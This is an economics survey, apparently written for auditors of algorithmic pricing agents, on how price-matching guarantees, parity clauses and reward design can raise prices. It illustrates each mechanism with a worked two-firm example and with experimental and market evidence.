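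The economist Kenneth Corts raised a different objection in the 1990s: a firm can use a price-beating guarantee to get around its rival's price-matching guarantee. Suppose both firms list 55 and match lower list prices. Firm 1 raises its list price to 56 and promises to beat any lower list price by 1%, so its customers pay 54.45. Firm 2's customers still pay 55, because firm 1's *list* price is not lower than firm 2's. Firm 1 now earns 2,049, and would earn 2,278 if it promised to beat lower list prices by 20%. Firm 2 has the same incentive, so the firms cannot sustain the high price.

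This works only if firm 2 responds to list prices. If its agent can see the 54.45 that customers actually pay, it matches that and the trick fails. Auditors should find out whether the data feed includes coupons, member discounts and refunds. The trouble of claiming a lower price also matters. *Opposite Effects of Meeting and Beating Competition*, a student thesis by Hollenberg, finds that when claiming is a hassle, a promise to beat a rival's price by a fixed amount can raise prices, while a promise only to match it can't. Presumably the fixed amount compensates customers for the hassle.

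Some economists think shops offer price-matching guarantees mainly to charge different customers different prices. Customers who don't compare prices pay a high list price, and those who do claim a rival's lower one. *Price Matching in Online Retail* (Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco, 2023) reports evidence for this from NewEgg, an American electronics retailer that put its guarantee on selected products for limited periods. The paper compares NewEgg's price changes with those for the same products on Amazon's British site, which the guarantee could hardly affect. NewEgg's prices rose by about 4.7% while the guarantee applied. Amazon's American prices for the same products did not change, although they should have risen if the guarantee had softened competition between the two retailers.

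Price discrimination is a serious alternative explanation for a rule like "match any lower price a customer shows us", but a poor one for an agent that changes its price for everyone. Price discrimination can also make competition tougher. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* describes customers who prefer one store but look up a rival's price to claim a match at the store they prefer. That store loses full-price sales to these claims, so it has more reason to compete for other customers. If enough customers claim matches this way, guarantees lower prices overall.

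In *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms*, Robbiano (2025) recommends requiring firms to pay refunds automatically, so that customers who never ask don't pay more than those who do. According to Hviid and Shaffer, though, guarantees can support monopoly prices only when matching is automatic. Their argument is more convincing, because Robbiano's one-period analysis allows for an equilibrium with high prices and then rules it out with little more than the observation that firms would profit from undercutting, even though automatic matching removes that profit.

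Guarantees could also signal that a shop really is cheap. Moorthy and Winter (2006), whose work Bottasso and colleagues summarise, studied 46 Canadian retailers and found that those offering guarantees were mainly low-cost, low-service chains. A shop with low costs loses little by promising to match, so customers who can't check every price may reasonably take the promise as a sign of low prices.

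However, the signal can undermine itself. If customers believe that shops with guarantees are cheap, those who find searching a burden will buy there without looking further, and the shops can then charge more. *Price matching guarantees as a direct signal of low prices (2019)* notes that, for this reason, earlier models needed large differences between firms for the signal to work. Signalling can't justify a matching rule hidden in an agent's prompt, because customers never see it. Customers don't seem to be wary of public guarantees, though. In the experiments in *Failing to Suspect Collusion in Price-Matching Guarantees*, participants preferred markets where sellers offered them.

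According to *Output Decisions and Price Matching*, when firms choose prices and output at the same time, the option to match leads to the Cournot outcome, and a laboratory experiment confirmed this. In the two-agent market, the Cournot price is 46. An agent that also decides how much stock to order may therefore raise prices by less than the simple theory predicts.

### Laboratory markets

In theory, when all sellers of an identical product offer price-matching guarantees, any price between the competitive and the monopoly level can be an equilibrium. Dugar (2007), in *Price-Matching Guarantees and Equilibrium Selection in a Homogenous Product Market*, had people play the part of sellers to test which equilibrium they would choose. The guarantees helped them collude, which largely settled the question in favour of high prices.

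Fatás Juberías and Máñez Castillejo (2007), in *Are low-price promises collusion guarantees?*, ran an experiment with two sellers whose products differed somewhat, as in the two-agent market. When both sellers had to charge the lower of the two posted prices, prices moved quickly and fully to the collusive level. According to the working-paper version, *Are Low-Price Compromises Collusion Guarantees?*, almost all participants adopted this guarantee when it was optional, and prices again came very close to the collusive level. In an earlier draft, Fatas and Mañez report that prices without any guarantee were close to the Nash equilibrium.

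These experiments are close to paired tests, but they omit much of what the objections are about, such as shoppers who don't bother to claim the guarantee. Cost differences between firms also matter. In *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, guarantees raised prices significantly when two sellers had equal costs. When costs differed, sellers used guarantees less, average prices were lower, and prices approached the collusive level more slowly.

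Deck and Wilson's experiments most closely resemble pricing by agents, because participants could hand pricing over to an automated rule. Bottasso and colleagues report that price matching in these experiments led to significantly higher prices than the other available rules. According to Brown and MacKay, participants who used automated matching also earned more than those who set prices by hand. Firms can therefore end up with matching rules because those rules earn more, without anyone intending to soften competition.

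### Supermarkets, tyres, petrol and electronics

Evidence from real shops is more mixed. According to Bottasso and colleagues, Hess and Gerstner (1991) followed 114 products in American supermarkets and grocery stores from 1984 to 1986 and found prices about 1% to 2% higher once a store introduced a guarantee. In Britain, Mañez (2006) studied three supermarkets in South Coventry and found that prices fell after one of them promised to *beat* its rivals' prices. Corts's argument might explain the difference, but a study of three shops is too small to show whether it does.

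*On the Use of Low-Price Guarantees to Discourage Price-Cutting* (Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer, 2005) compared pairs of advertised prices for similar tyres at the same time, one from a shop with a guarantee and one from a competitor without. *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees* cites this study as evidence that price matching leads to higher advertised tyre prices. It also cites a study of electronics in which price-*beating* promises were more consistent with high prices, the reverse of what Corts's argument would suggest. Comparing pairs of shops controls for the product and the date, but shops that offer guarantees may differ from their competitors in other ways, such as service.

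Mamadehussene (2021), in *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees*, tried to get around this by fitting a model of the tyre market and calculating what prices would have been without guarantees. He estimated that the guarantees raised the prices people paid by between 1% and 8%, and by up to 10% for the most price-sensitive buyers, who tend to be the poorest. This method is more direct than comparing advertised prices because it accounts for customers who claim a match, but the prices without guarantees are modelled rather than observed.

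The most detailed case is the German petrol market. On 27 May 2015, Shell began offering loyalty scheme members the lowest price among a set of nearby stations plus 2 cents a litre. Cabral, Duerr and colleagues (2021), in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion*, studied what happened next in part of western Germany.

At 12:01 on 24 June, 150 of the 254 stations in the Aral chain, Shell's biggest competitor, raised their prices by 3 cents. Within three hours, 168 of the 189 Shell stations followed. Stations had previously cut their prices through the day until the evening. After this, a midday increase became routine, and other chains gradually joined in. The researchers estimate that the midday increase raised prices by about 1 cent on average for the rest of the day.

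Cabral and colleagues argue that a price-matching guarantee makes it easier to *start* charging high prices. In the two-agent market, if firm 1 alone raises its price from 40 to 55, it earns only 1,350 while firm 2 earns 2,250, so firm 2 may well stay at 40. But if firm 1 automatically matches firm 2's price for all its customers, both still earn 1,800, so firm 1 loses nothing by listing 55 and firm 2 gains nothing by staying at 40. Shell's guarantee covered only members, so its effect would have been weaker.

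To test this, the researchers checked whether stations close to a Shell station were more likely to copy the midday increase. Stations one standard deviation closer were 54% more likely to do so. Distance to the nearest Aral station had a similar but smaller effect, even though Aral offered no guarantee, so some of the pattern is probably the ordinary tendency to follow a neighbour's increase. The guarantee seems to have contributed, but it is hard to say how much because Aral moved first and without one.

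The studies that involve Amazon disagree most clearly. According to Bottasso and colleagues, Zhuo (2017) tracked 150 products on Amazon while Target and Best Buy promised to match Amazon's prices. Amazon's prices were about six percentage points higher during the promise, and the increase was larger for products that had been cheap to begin with. The theory predicts this, since Amazon had less to gain from undercutting two large rivals that would match its prices. Yet Amazon did not react to NewEgg's guarantee. By contrast, Chen and Liu (2011) found that Best Buy's average prices fell by 1.6%, and its competitors' also fell, after Best Buy introduced price matching together with a promise to refund buyers if its own price later dropped.

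NewEgg is much smaller than Target or Best Buy, so Amazon may have had no reason to respond to it. The fall at Best Buy is harder to explain, because the company introduced two promises at once and the study measured only their combined effect.

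## Promises of equal prices across customers and outlets

When Best Buy promised refunds to buyers if its price later dropped, it tied today's price to its own future price. A matching rule ties it to a rival's price instead. Parity clauses all link a firm's own prices to each other, and three kinds are likely to turn up in an agent's instructions:

- "If our price falls within 30 days, refund earlier buyers the difference." Nieberding (2014), in *The Anticompetitive Potential of MFNs*, calls this a retroactive clause.
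- "Treat all customers alike", or "give our largest customer the best price we give anyone". These are contemporaneous clauses, because they compare prices at the same moment.
- "Never sell lower elsewhere." An online marketplace usually imposes this rule on the firms that sell through it, and economists call it platform parity.

Promises of equal prices sound fair to shoppers. They also make discounts more expensive for the firm, because it has to give each one to customers who would have paid the higher price.

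### Refunds when the price falls

Suppose a firm promises to refund past customers the difference if it later cuts its price. If it sold 60 units last month and cuts its price by 1 today, it owes those customers 60. In Cooper's model, having to pay this refund makes a higher price credible. The firm charges slightly more now, and its rival raises its own price because it knows the firm won't cut later.

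Take the two-agent market over two periods. Both agents set a price in each period, only firm 1 promises refunds, and agent 1's reward counts refunds as a cost. Suppose agent 1 charges $P$, somewhat above 40, in the first period. If it keeps that price in the second, agent 2's best response is $30 + P/4$. Agent 1 sets its first-period price without being able to influence agent 2's first-period price $r$, so it maximises

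$$(P-10)(100-2P+r) + (P-10)(130-1.75P).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $7.5P = 267.5 + r$. Agent 2's best response in the first period is also $r = 30 + P/4$, so $P = 41.03$ and $r = 40.26$.

Agent 1 keeps this price. A price of 40.06 would maximize its second-period profit before refunds, but cutting to that price would raise that profit by less than 2 and cost 56 in refunds.

| Firm 1's promise | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit, both periods | Firm 2's profit, both periods |
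|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Refund if the price falls | 41.03 | 40.26 | 3,612 | 3,662 |
| Price fixed in advance for both periods | 42.14 | 40.54 | 3,616 | 3,730 |

Firm 2 gains about five times as much as firm 1, because its rival charges more and it gives up no freedom of its own. Firm 1 still gains, so it has a reason to make the promise even without an agreement or threat. Each firm would prefer that the other make the promise.

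The effect is small. Firm 1's markup index rises to 0.07, and even if its price had to stay fixed for nine later periods instead of one, it would charge only 41.91. The limit is 42.14, the price the slower firm charges in Brown and MacKay's model, where the rival also responds to a price it can rely on.

Refund promises can do more damage when a price is already too high. Suppose both agents start at 50, and agent 1 considers only the current period's profit. Agent 2 soon drops to 42.50. Each reduction of 1 in agent 1's price would add at most 37.50 to its profit before refunds, but the refunds would cost at least 42.50. Agent 1 therefore stays at 50, where its firm earns 1,700 a period, although the firm would earn 1,800 if both agents charged 40.

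Auditors should also check how the reward code calculates refunds. The refund must be zero when the price rises, but Nieberding's worked example leaves out that limit. The firm in the example therefore collects money from its old customers when it raises its price from 10 to 15.14. If agent 1's reward had the same mistake, a first-period price of 40 would lead to second-period prices of 56 for agent 1 and 44 for its rival.

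Refund promises can also strengthen a matching rule. If only one firm offers a price-matching guarantee, prices stay at 40 because that firm still wants to undercut its rival. In later work by Hviid and Shaffer, the firm also promises to match its own future price, so undercutting triggers refunds. Hviid (2015) reports in *Vertical Agreements Between Suppliers and Retailers That Specify a Relative Price Relationship* that one firm's combined promise can keep prices above the competitive level. An auditor who tests the two clauses separately could miss this effect.

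On its own, a refund promise is probably weaker than a "meet or release" clause, which commits the seller to match a better offer or let the customer go. Schnitzer (1994), in *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, compared the two in a model of two firms selling identical durable goods and found that meet-or-release clauses had the greater potential to raise prices.

### One price for every customer

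Suppose a seller supplies 90 units to a large buyer at 40, and a small buyer asks for 10 units at 36. The discount of 4 per unit costs the seller 40. If the seller has promised the large buyer its best price, the discount applies to all 100 units and costs 400, so the seller can truthfully tell the small buyer that it cannot afford the discount. Nieberding describes a bargaining model by Cooper and Fries in which a seller uses such a promise to one buyer to get a higher price from the next.

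The large buyer may want the clause for its effect on competitors. The Department of Justice alleged that Delta Dental's clause discouraged dentists in Rhode Island from charging rival dental plans less, because they would then have had to cut their fees to Delta too.

The effect of the rule "treat all customers alike" depends on how customers differ. Suppose that each firm in the two-agent market also has captive customers, who never consider the rival and buy $100 - p$ units in total. Without the rule, each firm charges these customers 55 and everyone else 40, and earns 3,825. If both firms must charge a single price, they settle at 46 and earn 3,888 each. A firm that cuts its price to win customers who compare prices must now give its captive customers the same discount, so both firms compete less hard.

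The captive customers pay 9 less and the others pay 6 more. The average price per unit falls from 46.43 to 46, so auditors need to compare prices for each group separately.

Neither firm would adopt this rule alone. A firm that did would earn 3,721 while its rival earned 3,985, and a firm whose rival already has the rule also does better without it. Besanko and Lyon (1993) similarly find in *Equilibrium Incentives for Most-Favored Customer Clauses in Oligopolistic Industry* that, unlike in Cooper's model of refunds, not adopting a contemporaneous clause can be a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. This reluctance offers some protection when firms write their own instructions, but not when both buy software from a vendor that switches the rule on by default.

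### The same price on every platform

Platform parity raises prices mainly through the fees platforms charge. *The Effects of Platform Most-Favored-Nation Clauses on Competition and Entry* (Boik and Corts, 2016) studies a single seller who lists a product on two platforms. The platforms set per-unit fees, and then the seller sets the prices.

The running example's numbers work here too. Let the seller's unit cost be 10, let the platforms have no costs, and let sales on platform $i$ be $100 - 2p_i + p_j$, where the prices are now those on the two platforms. With fees $f_1$ and $f_2$, the seller's best prices are

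$$p_i = 55 + f_i/2 \quad\text{without parity}, \qquad p = 55 + (f_1+f_2)/4 \quad\text{with parity}.$$

Suppose platform 1 raises its fee by 4. Without parity, the seller raises its price there by 2, and platform 1 loses four sales, two of them to platform 2. With parity, the seller has to raise both prices together, so it raises each by 1, and each platform loses one sale. Platform 1 therefore loses a quarter as many sales from the same fee increase, and platform 2 loses one sale instead of gaining two.

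Both platforms have this incentive, so both raise their fees:

| | Fee | Price to buyers | Sales per platform | Profit per platform | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 30 | 70 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 |
| No parity, platforms collude on fees | 45 | 77.50 | 22.5 | 1,012.50 | 1,012.50 |
| Parity on both platforms | 60 | 85 | 15 | 900 | 450 |

Parity leads to higher prices than a cartel of platforms would choose. A cartel would take into account that a fee increase on one platform also reduces sales on the other, but platforms that set their fees separately ignore this.

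In this example, the platforms gain nothing from parity, and the seller and its customers lose a great deal. Boik and Corts show that with linear demand, the platforms gain only if, when customers leave one platform because of its price, more than half of them go to the other, and here exactly half do. In an earlier model by Johnson, parity always raises industry profits. Boik and Corts attribute the difference to Johnson's assumption that total purchases stay the same until the price reaches a cutoff.

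A seller facing such fees might leave one platform. In the example, it would earn about 759, more than 450, by committing to a single platform before that platform set its fee. Boik and Corts find other cases in which the seller accepts the high fees because being on two platforms brings enough additional customers.

Parity also makes it harder for a low-fee platform to get started. Suppose a newcomer charges a fee of 10 while the incumbent charges 30. Without parity, the seller lists the product at 60 on the newcomer's site and 70 on the incumbent's, and the newcomer sells 50 units while the incumbent sells 20. With parity, the price is 65 on both sites and each sells 35. Half the benefit of the newcomer's low fee goes to the incumbent's customers.

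Fletcher and Hviid recount in *Broad Retail Price MFN Clauses* that Skoosh, a small hotel-booking site, complained to the British authorities. Skoosh wanted to fund extra discounts on rooms out of its own commission, and said that the larger sites' agreements with hotels prevented it.

Parity does not always keep newcomers out, because higher fees also make the business more attractive to a newcomer that resembles the incumbent. In one of Boik and Corts's numerical examples, where a basic service saves the newcomer little, parity raises the highest fixed cost at which entry is profitable from 8.2 to 11.1. In another, where it saves a lot, parity lowers that limit from 13.85 to 12.75. Newcomers that enter despite parity choose a service closer to the incumbent's.

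In a paired test of a "never sell lower elsewhere" clause, the platforms must be able to reset their fees. If both fees stay at 30, the seller's best price is 70 with or without the clause, and the test will show no effect.

### Why parity is closer to price matching

An ordinary most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause is a promise to the buyer, whereas platform parity is an agreement between a seller and a platform about what a third person, the shopper, will pay. Hviid therefore considers the usual name for platform parity, "platform MFN", misleading. He thinks it works more like a promise by the platform that no competing outlet will undercut it.

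Most of the objections to the theory of price matching don't apply to parity. Shoppers have no refund to claim, so the trouble of claiming one can't weaken the clause, and the tactic Corts describes with price-beating guarantees fails for the same reason. The possible benefits of price matching don't apply either, because shoppers can't learn which shop is cheap from a clause they have never heard of, and shops can't use it to separate those who compare prices from those who don't. Hviid concludes that the effects of price matching that could plausibly carry over to parity all harm consumers, though he thinks this justifies scrutiny rather than automatic condemnation.

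He also doubts that parity helps firms punish price cuts. Parity reduces competition between platforms, but the sellers set the prices. An auditor who finds a parity clause should check the platforms' fees for its effect before looking for price wars.

### When suppliers demand parity from a shop

A supplier can also forbid a shop from charging more for its product than for a rival's. Credit card companies do this when they prohibit shops from adding a surcharge for using their card. *Vertical Most-Favored-Nation Restraints and Credit Card No-Surcharge Rules* (Carlton and Winter, 2018) finds that the rule can push prices above the monopoly level. Carlton and Winter have both worked against card companies in competition cases.

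If the firms in the two-agent market sell through shops that compete so hard that they add nothing to the wholesale price, wholesale and retail prices are both 40 without the rule. If both firms impose the rule, shops have to charge the same price for both products, and competition makes that price the average of the two wholesale prices. A firm that raises its wholesale price by 1 then raises both its own retail price and its rival's by 0.50, so it loses half a unit of sales, compared with two units without the rule.

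Firm $i$ then earns $(w_i - 10)(100 - (w_1+w_2)/2)$, where $w_i$ is its wholesale price. Both firms settle at 70, a markup index of 2. Each sells 30 units and earns 1,800, the same as it earned at 40. Carlton and Winter find that with linear demand each firm adopts the rule whatever the other does, even when both end up worse off.

The shops may not notice any of this. Both wholesale prices are 70, so a shop would charge the same for both products even without the clause. Its manager could honestly say that the clause makes no difference, and its agent's logs would contain no case where the clause changed a price. The clause works by changing what would happen if one supplier cut its wholesale price, so a test has to include such a cut and let the suppliers respond.

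This result assumes that shops must stock both products. Carlton and Winter show that a single powerful supplier can't profit from the rule at all if competitive shops can drop a product and customers have an alternative that competing suppliers sell at cost. They think their first assumption suits the credit card market because few large shops could refuse a major card.

### Experiments, medicines, e-books and hotels

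In the dispute over lead additives for petrol, the Federal Trade Commission objected to most-favoured-customer clauses together with public advance notice of price increases. *The Effects of Market Practices in Oligopolistic Markets* (Grether and Plott, 1981) tested whether such practices affected prices in laboratory markets with a similar structure. Plott consulted for the Commission on the case, and the Commission paid for some of the early experiments.

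Holt and Scheffman report that without the practices, prices stayed close to the competitive level. With all of them in place, prices rose to about midway between that level and the Cournot price, which in the two-agent market would be a price of 43. These prices were lower than Grether and Plott's own theory had predicted, and sellers rarely managed to use advance notice to coordinate on higher ones. There were too few experiments to separate the effect of the customer clauses from that of advance notice.

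The best evidence from a real market concerns Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. From 1991, a federal rule entitled Medicaid to a drug maker's best price in some cases. A manufacturer that gave a large discount to another buyer might then have to give it to Medicaid too. Scott Morton (1997), in *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules*, studied what happened to prices. (She is the economist who later wrote about contracts that reference rivals.)

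Prices of branded drugs that faced generic competitors rose by 4% on average. Generic manufacturers raised their prices more where they had fewer competitors, which is consistent with a response to the brands' higher prices. Prices of branded drugs still under patent showed no significant increase, and the 1996 working paper found little change in hospital prices.

This pattern supports the theory better than a general rise in drug prices would, because the largest effects appeared where firms had rivals to respond to. The effects are still modest. The rule also did much of what the government wanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that federal and state governments saved $1.8 billion in 1994, although higher prices for other federal agencies offset part of that.

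A later reform, in 2010, increased the minimum rebate that Medicaid receives on every drug. If the minimum discount rises from 15% to 23%, for example, a manufacturer can offer a private insurer 20% off without owing Medicaid anything more under the best-price clause. *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* finds that the reform reduced spending on drugs outside Medicaid by 2.5%. The evidence for the fall in spending is stronger than the evidence that the clause explains it, because the paper relies on a simplified bargaining model to link the two.

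E-books are a more famous example but a worse test. When Apple launched the iPad in 2010, an interviewer asked Steve Jobs why anyone would pay Apple $14.99 for a book that cost $9.99 on Amazon. Jobs replied that the prices would be the same. Fletcher and Hviid explain that Apple's contracts required publishers to charge no more in its store than on other platforms.

But the publishers took over setting retail prices from the shops at the same time. Hviid describes a model by Johnson in which that change alone raises prices at first, because shops no longer sell cheaply to lock customers into their reading devices, and lowers them later. In a model by Foros, Kind and Shaffer, parity matters because it helps bring about that change. American settlements later removed both parity and publisher pricing from five publishers' contracts, so comparing prices before and after the settlements measures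 the combined effect of the two terms.

In 2015, Booking.com promised the French, Italian and Swedish authorities that it would drop its broad parity clauses, which stopped hotels from charging less on other booking sites. It could keep narrow ones, which only stop a hotel from charging less on its own website. Comparing room prices before and after that change therefore can't show what would happen without any parity clause. The comparison may also be a poor guide to long-run effects if booking sites take time to change their commissions.

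### What the clauses might be good for

Platforms' best defence of these promises is that sellers would otherwise gain customers through them without paying. A price comparison site pays to attract shoppers, who may then use it to find an insurer and buy from the insurer directly. In British motor insurance, according to Hviid, around 77% of consumers searched on comparison sites, but only 20% to 30% of purchases went through them. If insurers always charged less on their own websites, the comparison sites might not earn enough to survive.

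The narrow clause "Never charge less on our own site than on the marketplace" is enough to protect the marketplace from losing sales to the seller's own website, and it still allows a cheaper marketplace to offer a lower price. The broader clause "Never sell lower elsewhere" also prevents that lower price, so a firm that uses it needs a further reason.

In long supply contracts, a most-favoured-nation clause can reduce the cost of bargaining. If the seller's costs fall, the seller can renegotiate one price and apply the result to every customer with the clause. Hviid thinks this saving is unlikely to matter on platforms, where most sales are one-off purchases. It should also matter less when software does the negotiating, because another round of bargaining then costs very little.

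Refund promises can reassure early buyers. People who expect a price to fall may wait, and a seller who can't convince them otherwise may have to start with a low price. A refund promise solves this by making later discounts expensive, so it helps the seller by keeping prices high. Hviid accepts this as a defence only if the seller has large initial costs, such as product development, that it couldn't otherwise recover. Apple similarly argued that it needed its parity clause to enter the e-book market.

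## Rewards that count something besides the firm's own profit

Matching rules and parity clauses restrict the prices an agent may charge. A firm can also soften competition by changing what its agent's reward counts, while leaving the agent free to charge any price.

Owners of large firms leave pricing to managers but decide what the managers' pay depends on. John Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that an owner who wants only profit may earn more by paying the manager for something other than profit, because rivals respond to how the manager behaves. Economists call this strategic delegation.

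### Overstating the cost

Let the owner of each firm in the two-agent market tell its agent what a unit costs to make. The true cost is 10, but firm 1 may declare some other figure $d_1$. This makes the agent's declared objective, the payoff it is told to pursue, different from the firm's true profit. Agent 1 now maximises $(p_1 - d_1)(100 - 2p_1 + p_2)$, so its best response is $25 + d_1/2 + p_2/4$. If firm 2 declares $d_2$, agent 1's price settles at

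$$p_1 = \frac{100}{3} + \frac{8d_1 + 2d_2}{15}.$$

Adding 1 to $d_1$ raises agent 1's price by 0.53 and its rival's by 0.13. Firm 1 overstates its cost to get the increase in its rival's price. If firm 2 declares its true cost, firm 1 does best by declaring 14.02, which leads to prices of 42.14 and 40.54 and profits of 1,808 and 1,865. The slow firm and its fast rival in Brown and MacKay's model have the same prices and profits. Overstating its cost therefore gives firm 1 the same benefit as setting its price first.

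Both owners have this incentive. When agent 1 raises its price by 1, agent 2 follows by a quarter, so firm 1 loses 1.75 units of sales instead of 2. An owner who takes this into account wants a price at which

$$100 - 2p_i + p_j = 1.75(p_i - 10).$$

With equal prices this gives a price of 42.73, which an agent charges if its owner declares a cost of 14.09. Each firm earns 1,874, which is 74 more than with honest declarations, and the markup index rises to 0.18. This involves no agreement or threat of retaliation, and each agent follows its instructions exactly.

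A firm can end up with such a figure innocently. An accountant might add 4 per unit for rent and head-office salaries, which don't change when the firm sells one more unit. If both firms do this, prices rise by 2.67. Auditors should therefore compare the cost in the reward code with the actual cost of an extra unit.

### Bonuses for sales, market share and beating a rival

Vickers considered managers who earn a bonus for every unit they sell. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, write this objective as $(P - c)q_i + a_iq_i$, where $a_i$ is the bonus, which is equivalent to declaring a cost of $c - a_i$. If both agents in the running example earn a bonus of 5 per unit, each acts as if its cost were 5, and the price falls to 36.67. An agent that maximises revenue acts as if its cost were zero.

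A reward can also include the rival's profit. If agent $i$ maximises its own firm's profit plus $\theta$ times the rival's, and both agents use the same weight, the price is

$$p = \frac{120 - 10\theta}{3 - \theta}.$$

This is the same formula as the one for the price when one agent matched the other partway through the day, with $\theta$ replacing the share of the day remaining. A reward that includes half the rival's profit raises prices exactly as much as a rule that matches the rival after twelve hours.

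| What both agents' rewards count | Price | Markup index | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 40 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Own profit, with a declared cost of 14.09 | 42.73 | 0.18 | 1,874 |
| Own profit plus half the rival's | 46 | 0.40 | 1,944 |
| Own profit plus all of the rival's | 55 | 1 | 2,025 |
| Own profit minus half the rival's | 35.71 | −0.29 | 1,653 |
| Own profit plus 10 points per percentage point of market share | 36.09 | −0.26 | 1,667 |
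| Revenue only | 33.33 | −0.44 | 1,556 |

Sales and relative-performance targets lower prices because they reward the agent for a price cut by more than the cut adds to the firm's profit. A price cut of 1 takes one customer from the rival, which loses its margin on that customer. An agent rewarded for its rival's losses counts that lost margin as a gain, so it cuts further. An agent rewarded for revenue also cuts further, because it ignores the cost of making the extra units.

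*Organizational design* (2010) notes that executive pay frequently depends on performance relative to competitors, including targets for market share. A firm that copies such a target into its pricing agent will probably lower its own profit. If only agent 1's reward subtracts half its rival's profit, agent 1 charges 36.13 and the rival charges 39.03. Firm 1's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,745, while firm 2 earns 1,686. A dashboard that ranks the firms by profit would still show the change as a success, because firm 1 earns more than firm 2.

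Owners who understood the game would do the opposite. In Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition with differentiated products, managers receive less than the marginal profit from an extra sale. A declared cost of 14.09 has the same effect on agents because it amounts to a reward of 1.41 times profit minus 0.41 times revenue, which penalizes the agent for selling more. An auditor should look for clauses of this kind. A bonus for sales is much less likely to soften competition, though very low prices could hurt buyers later if they drive a rival out.

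### Why the owner's choice reverses when agents choose quantities

When owners tell their agents the true cost, agents that choose output reach the Cournot price of 46. If owners can declare any cost, each declares 5.26, because an agent that expects low costs produces more and its rival responds by producing less. The price falls to 43.16 and each firm's profit falls from 1,944 to 1,885. Both owners would be better off if neither misled its agent, but each gains by misleading its own, whichever nearby cost the other declares.

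Sklivas (1987) found that the same contrast holds in general. The incentives owners choose make firms that compete in quantities behave more like perfect competitors, and firms that compete in prices behave more like colluders.

Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let owners put any weight on the rival's profit in their agents' rewards. In the running example, each owner chooses a weight of $+1/3$ when the agents set prices, which softens competition, and $-1/5$ when they set quantities, which intensifies it. Both choices lead to a price of 43.75 and a profit of 1,898.

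This price is higher than the 42.73 that false costs produce. An agent with a weight of $1/3$ matches a third of its rival's price increases instead of a quarter, so the other owner has more to gain from a high price. The more an objective lets an agent respond to its rival, the more owners can soften competition.

Miller and Pazgal also consider the case where one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity. The weight an owner chooses then depends on which of these the *rival's* manager sets, not its own. An auditor who wants to predict which clause a firm would prefer therefore needs to know whether the rival's agent sets a price or a quantity.

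The owner's choice reverses between price-setting and quantity-setting, but the clause raises the price in both cases. A reward for half the rival's profit raises the price from 40 to 46 when both agents set prices, and from 46 to 50.91 when both set quantities.

### Users who mislead their own learning agents

The theory of delegation assumes managers who can work out an equilibrium. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) replaces them with software agents that use no-regret learning. Each user enters some parameters, such as a cost, into an agent, and the agents then play each other repeatedly. Kolumbus and Nisan call the users' choice of what to enter a meta-game, and ask whether entering the true parameters is an equilibrium of it.

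The objective a user enters changes how the agent behaves, and the other agents learn from that behaviour. Entering the firm's true profit may therefore not be the user's best choice, even though the agent tries to maximise whatever objective it is given.

Their main market example is a Cournot game in which the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs $1/2$. If both users report this cost honestly, each firm produces $1/6$ and earns $1/36$. If firm 1 alone reports a cost of $3/8$, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 earns $1/32$. When both users pursue this advantage, each reports a cost of $2/5$ and produces $1/5$. The price falls from $2/3$ to $3/5$, and each firm earns $1/50$.

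Buyers gain from this, and Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any two-firm market of this kind, the price in the meta-game is never higher than under honest reporting. A low-cost firm can sometimes report a cost so low that the other firm stops producing, and the low-cost firm then earns more than before. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs.

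Misreporting has different effects in other games. In one example, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, yet both players are better off once they misreport. In games like matching pennies, where one player's gain tends to be the other's loss, users often have reason to misreport but get the same payoffs as if everyone had been honest. The researchers' companion paper on auctions finds that users of bidding agents should report truthfully in a first-price auction and misreport in a second-price one, the reverse of the textbook advice for people who bid without an agent.

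Kolumbus and Nisan don't analyse firms that set prices, but the two-agent market is easy to add. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's inequality shows that agents that learn without regret end up at 40 when both objectives are honest. It also holds for any other pair of declared costs at which both firms keep selling. If $x$ and $y$ are the distances of the two prices from the equilibrium of the *declared* game, then

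$$\Phi = -\left[x^2 + y^2 + (x-y)^2\right],$$

whatever the declared costs are. Two such agents told that units cost 14.09 will therefore learn to charge 42.73. Here the users gain 74 each from misreporting and buyers pay for it.

Users choose more than an agent's parameters. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats the choice of language model as a game between users, who weigh an agent's results against the cost of running it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats an agent's learning speed as a similar commitment.

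### Can a secret objective commit a firm to anything?

The main objection to the theory is that firms don't publish their reward functions. If firm 2 cannot see the reward function firm 1 gave its agent, firm 2 cannot set its price in response to it.

At 42.73, the owner of firm 1 can gain by secretly entering the true cost of 10. Agent 1 then charges 40.68, and the firm earns 1,883 instead of 1,874, as long as firm 2's owner suspects nothing. But firm 2's owner can make the same calculation, so each owner expects the other to have entered the true cost. The only prices consistent with these expectations are 40 for both firms.

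Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version. Secret contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation if everyone knows that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, acknowledge that this calls much of the applied work into question, since outsiders can't observe most real contracts.

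Katz added that his conditions will typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner includes only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent. The overhead in the accountant's unit cost is one such term. Nobody put it there to influence the rival, so nobody has a reason to remove it secretly, and the rival can count on its effect.

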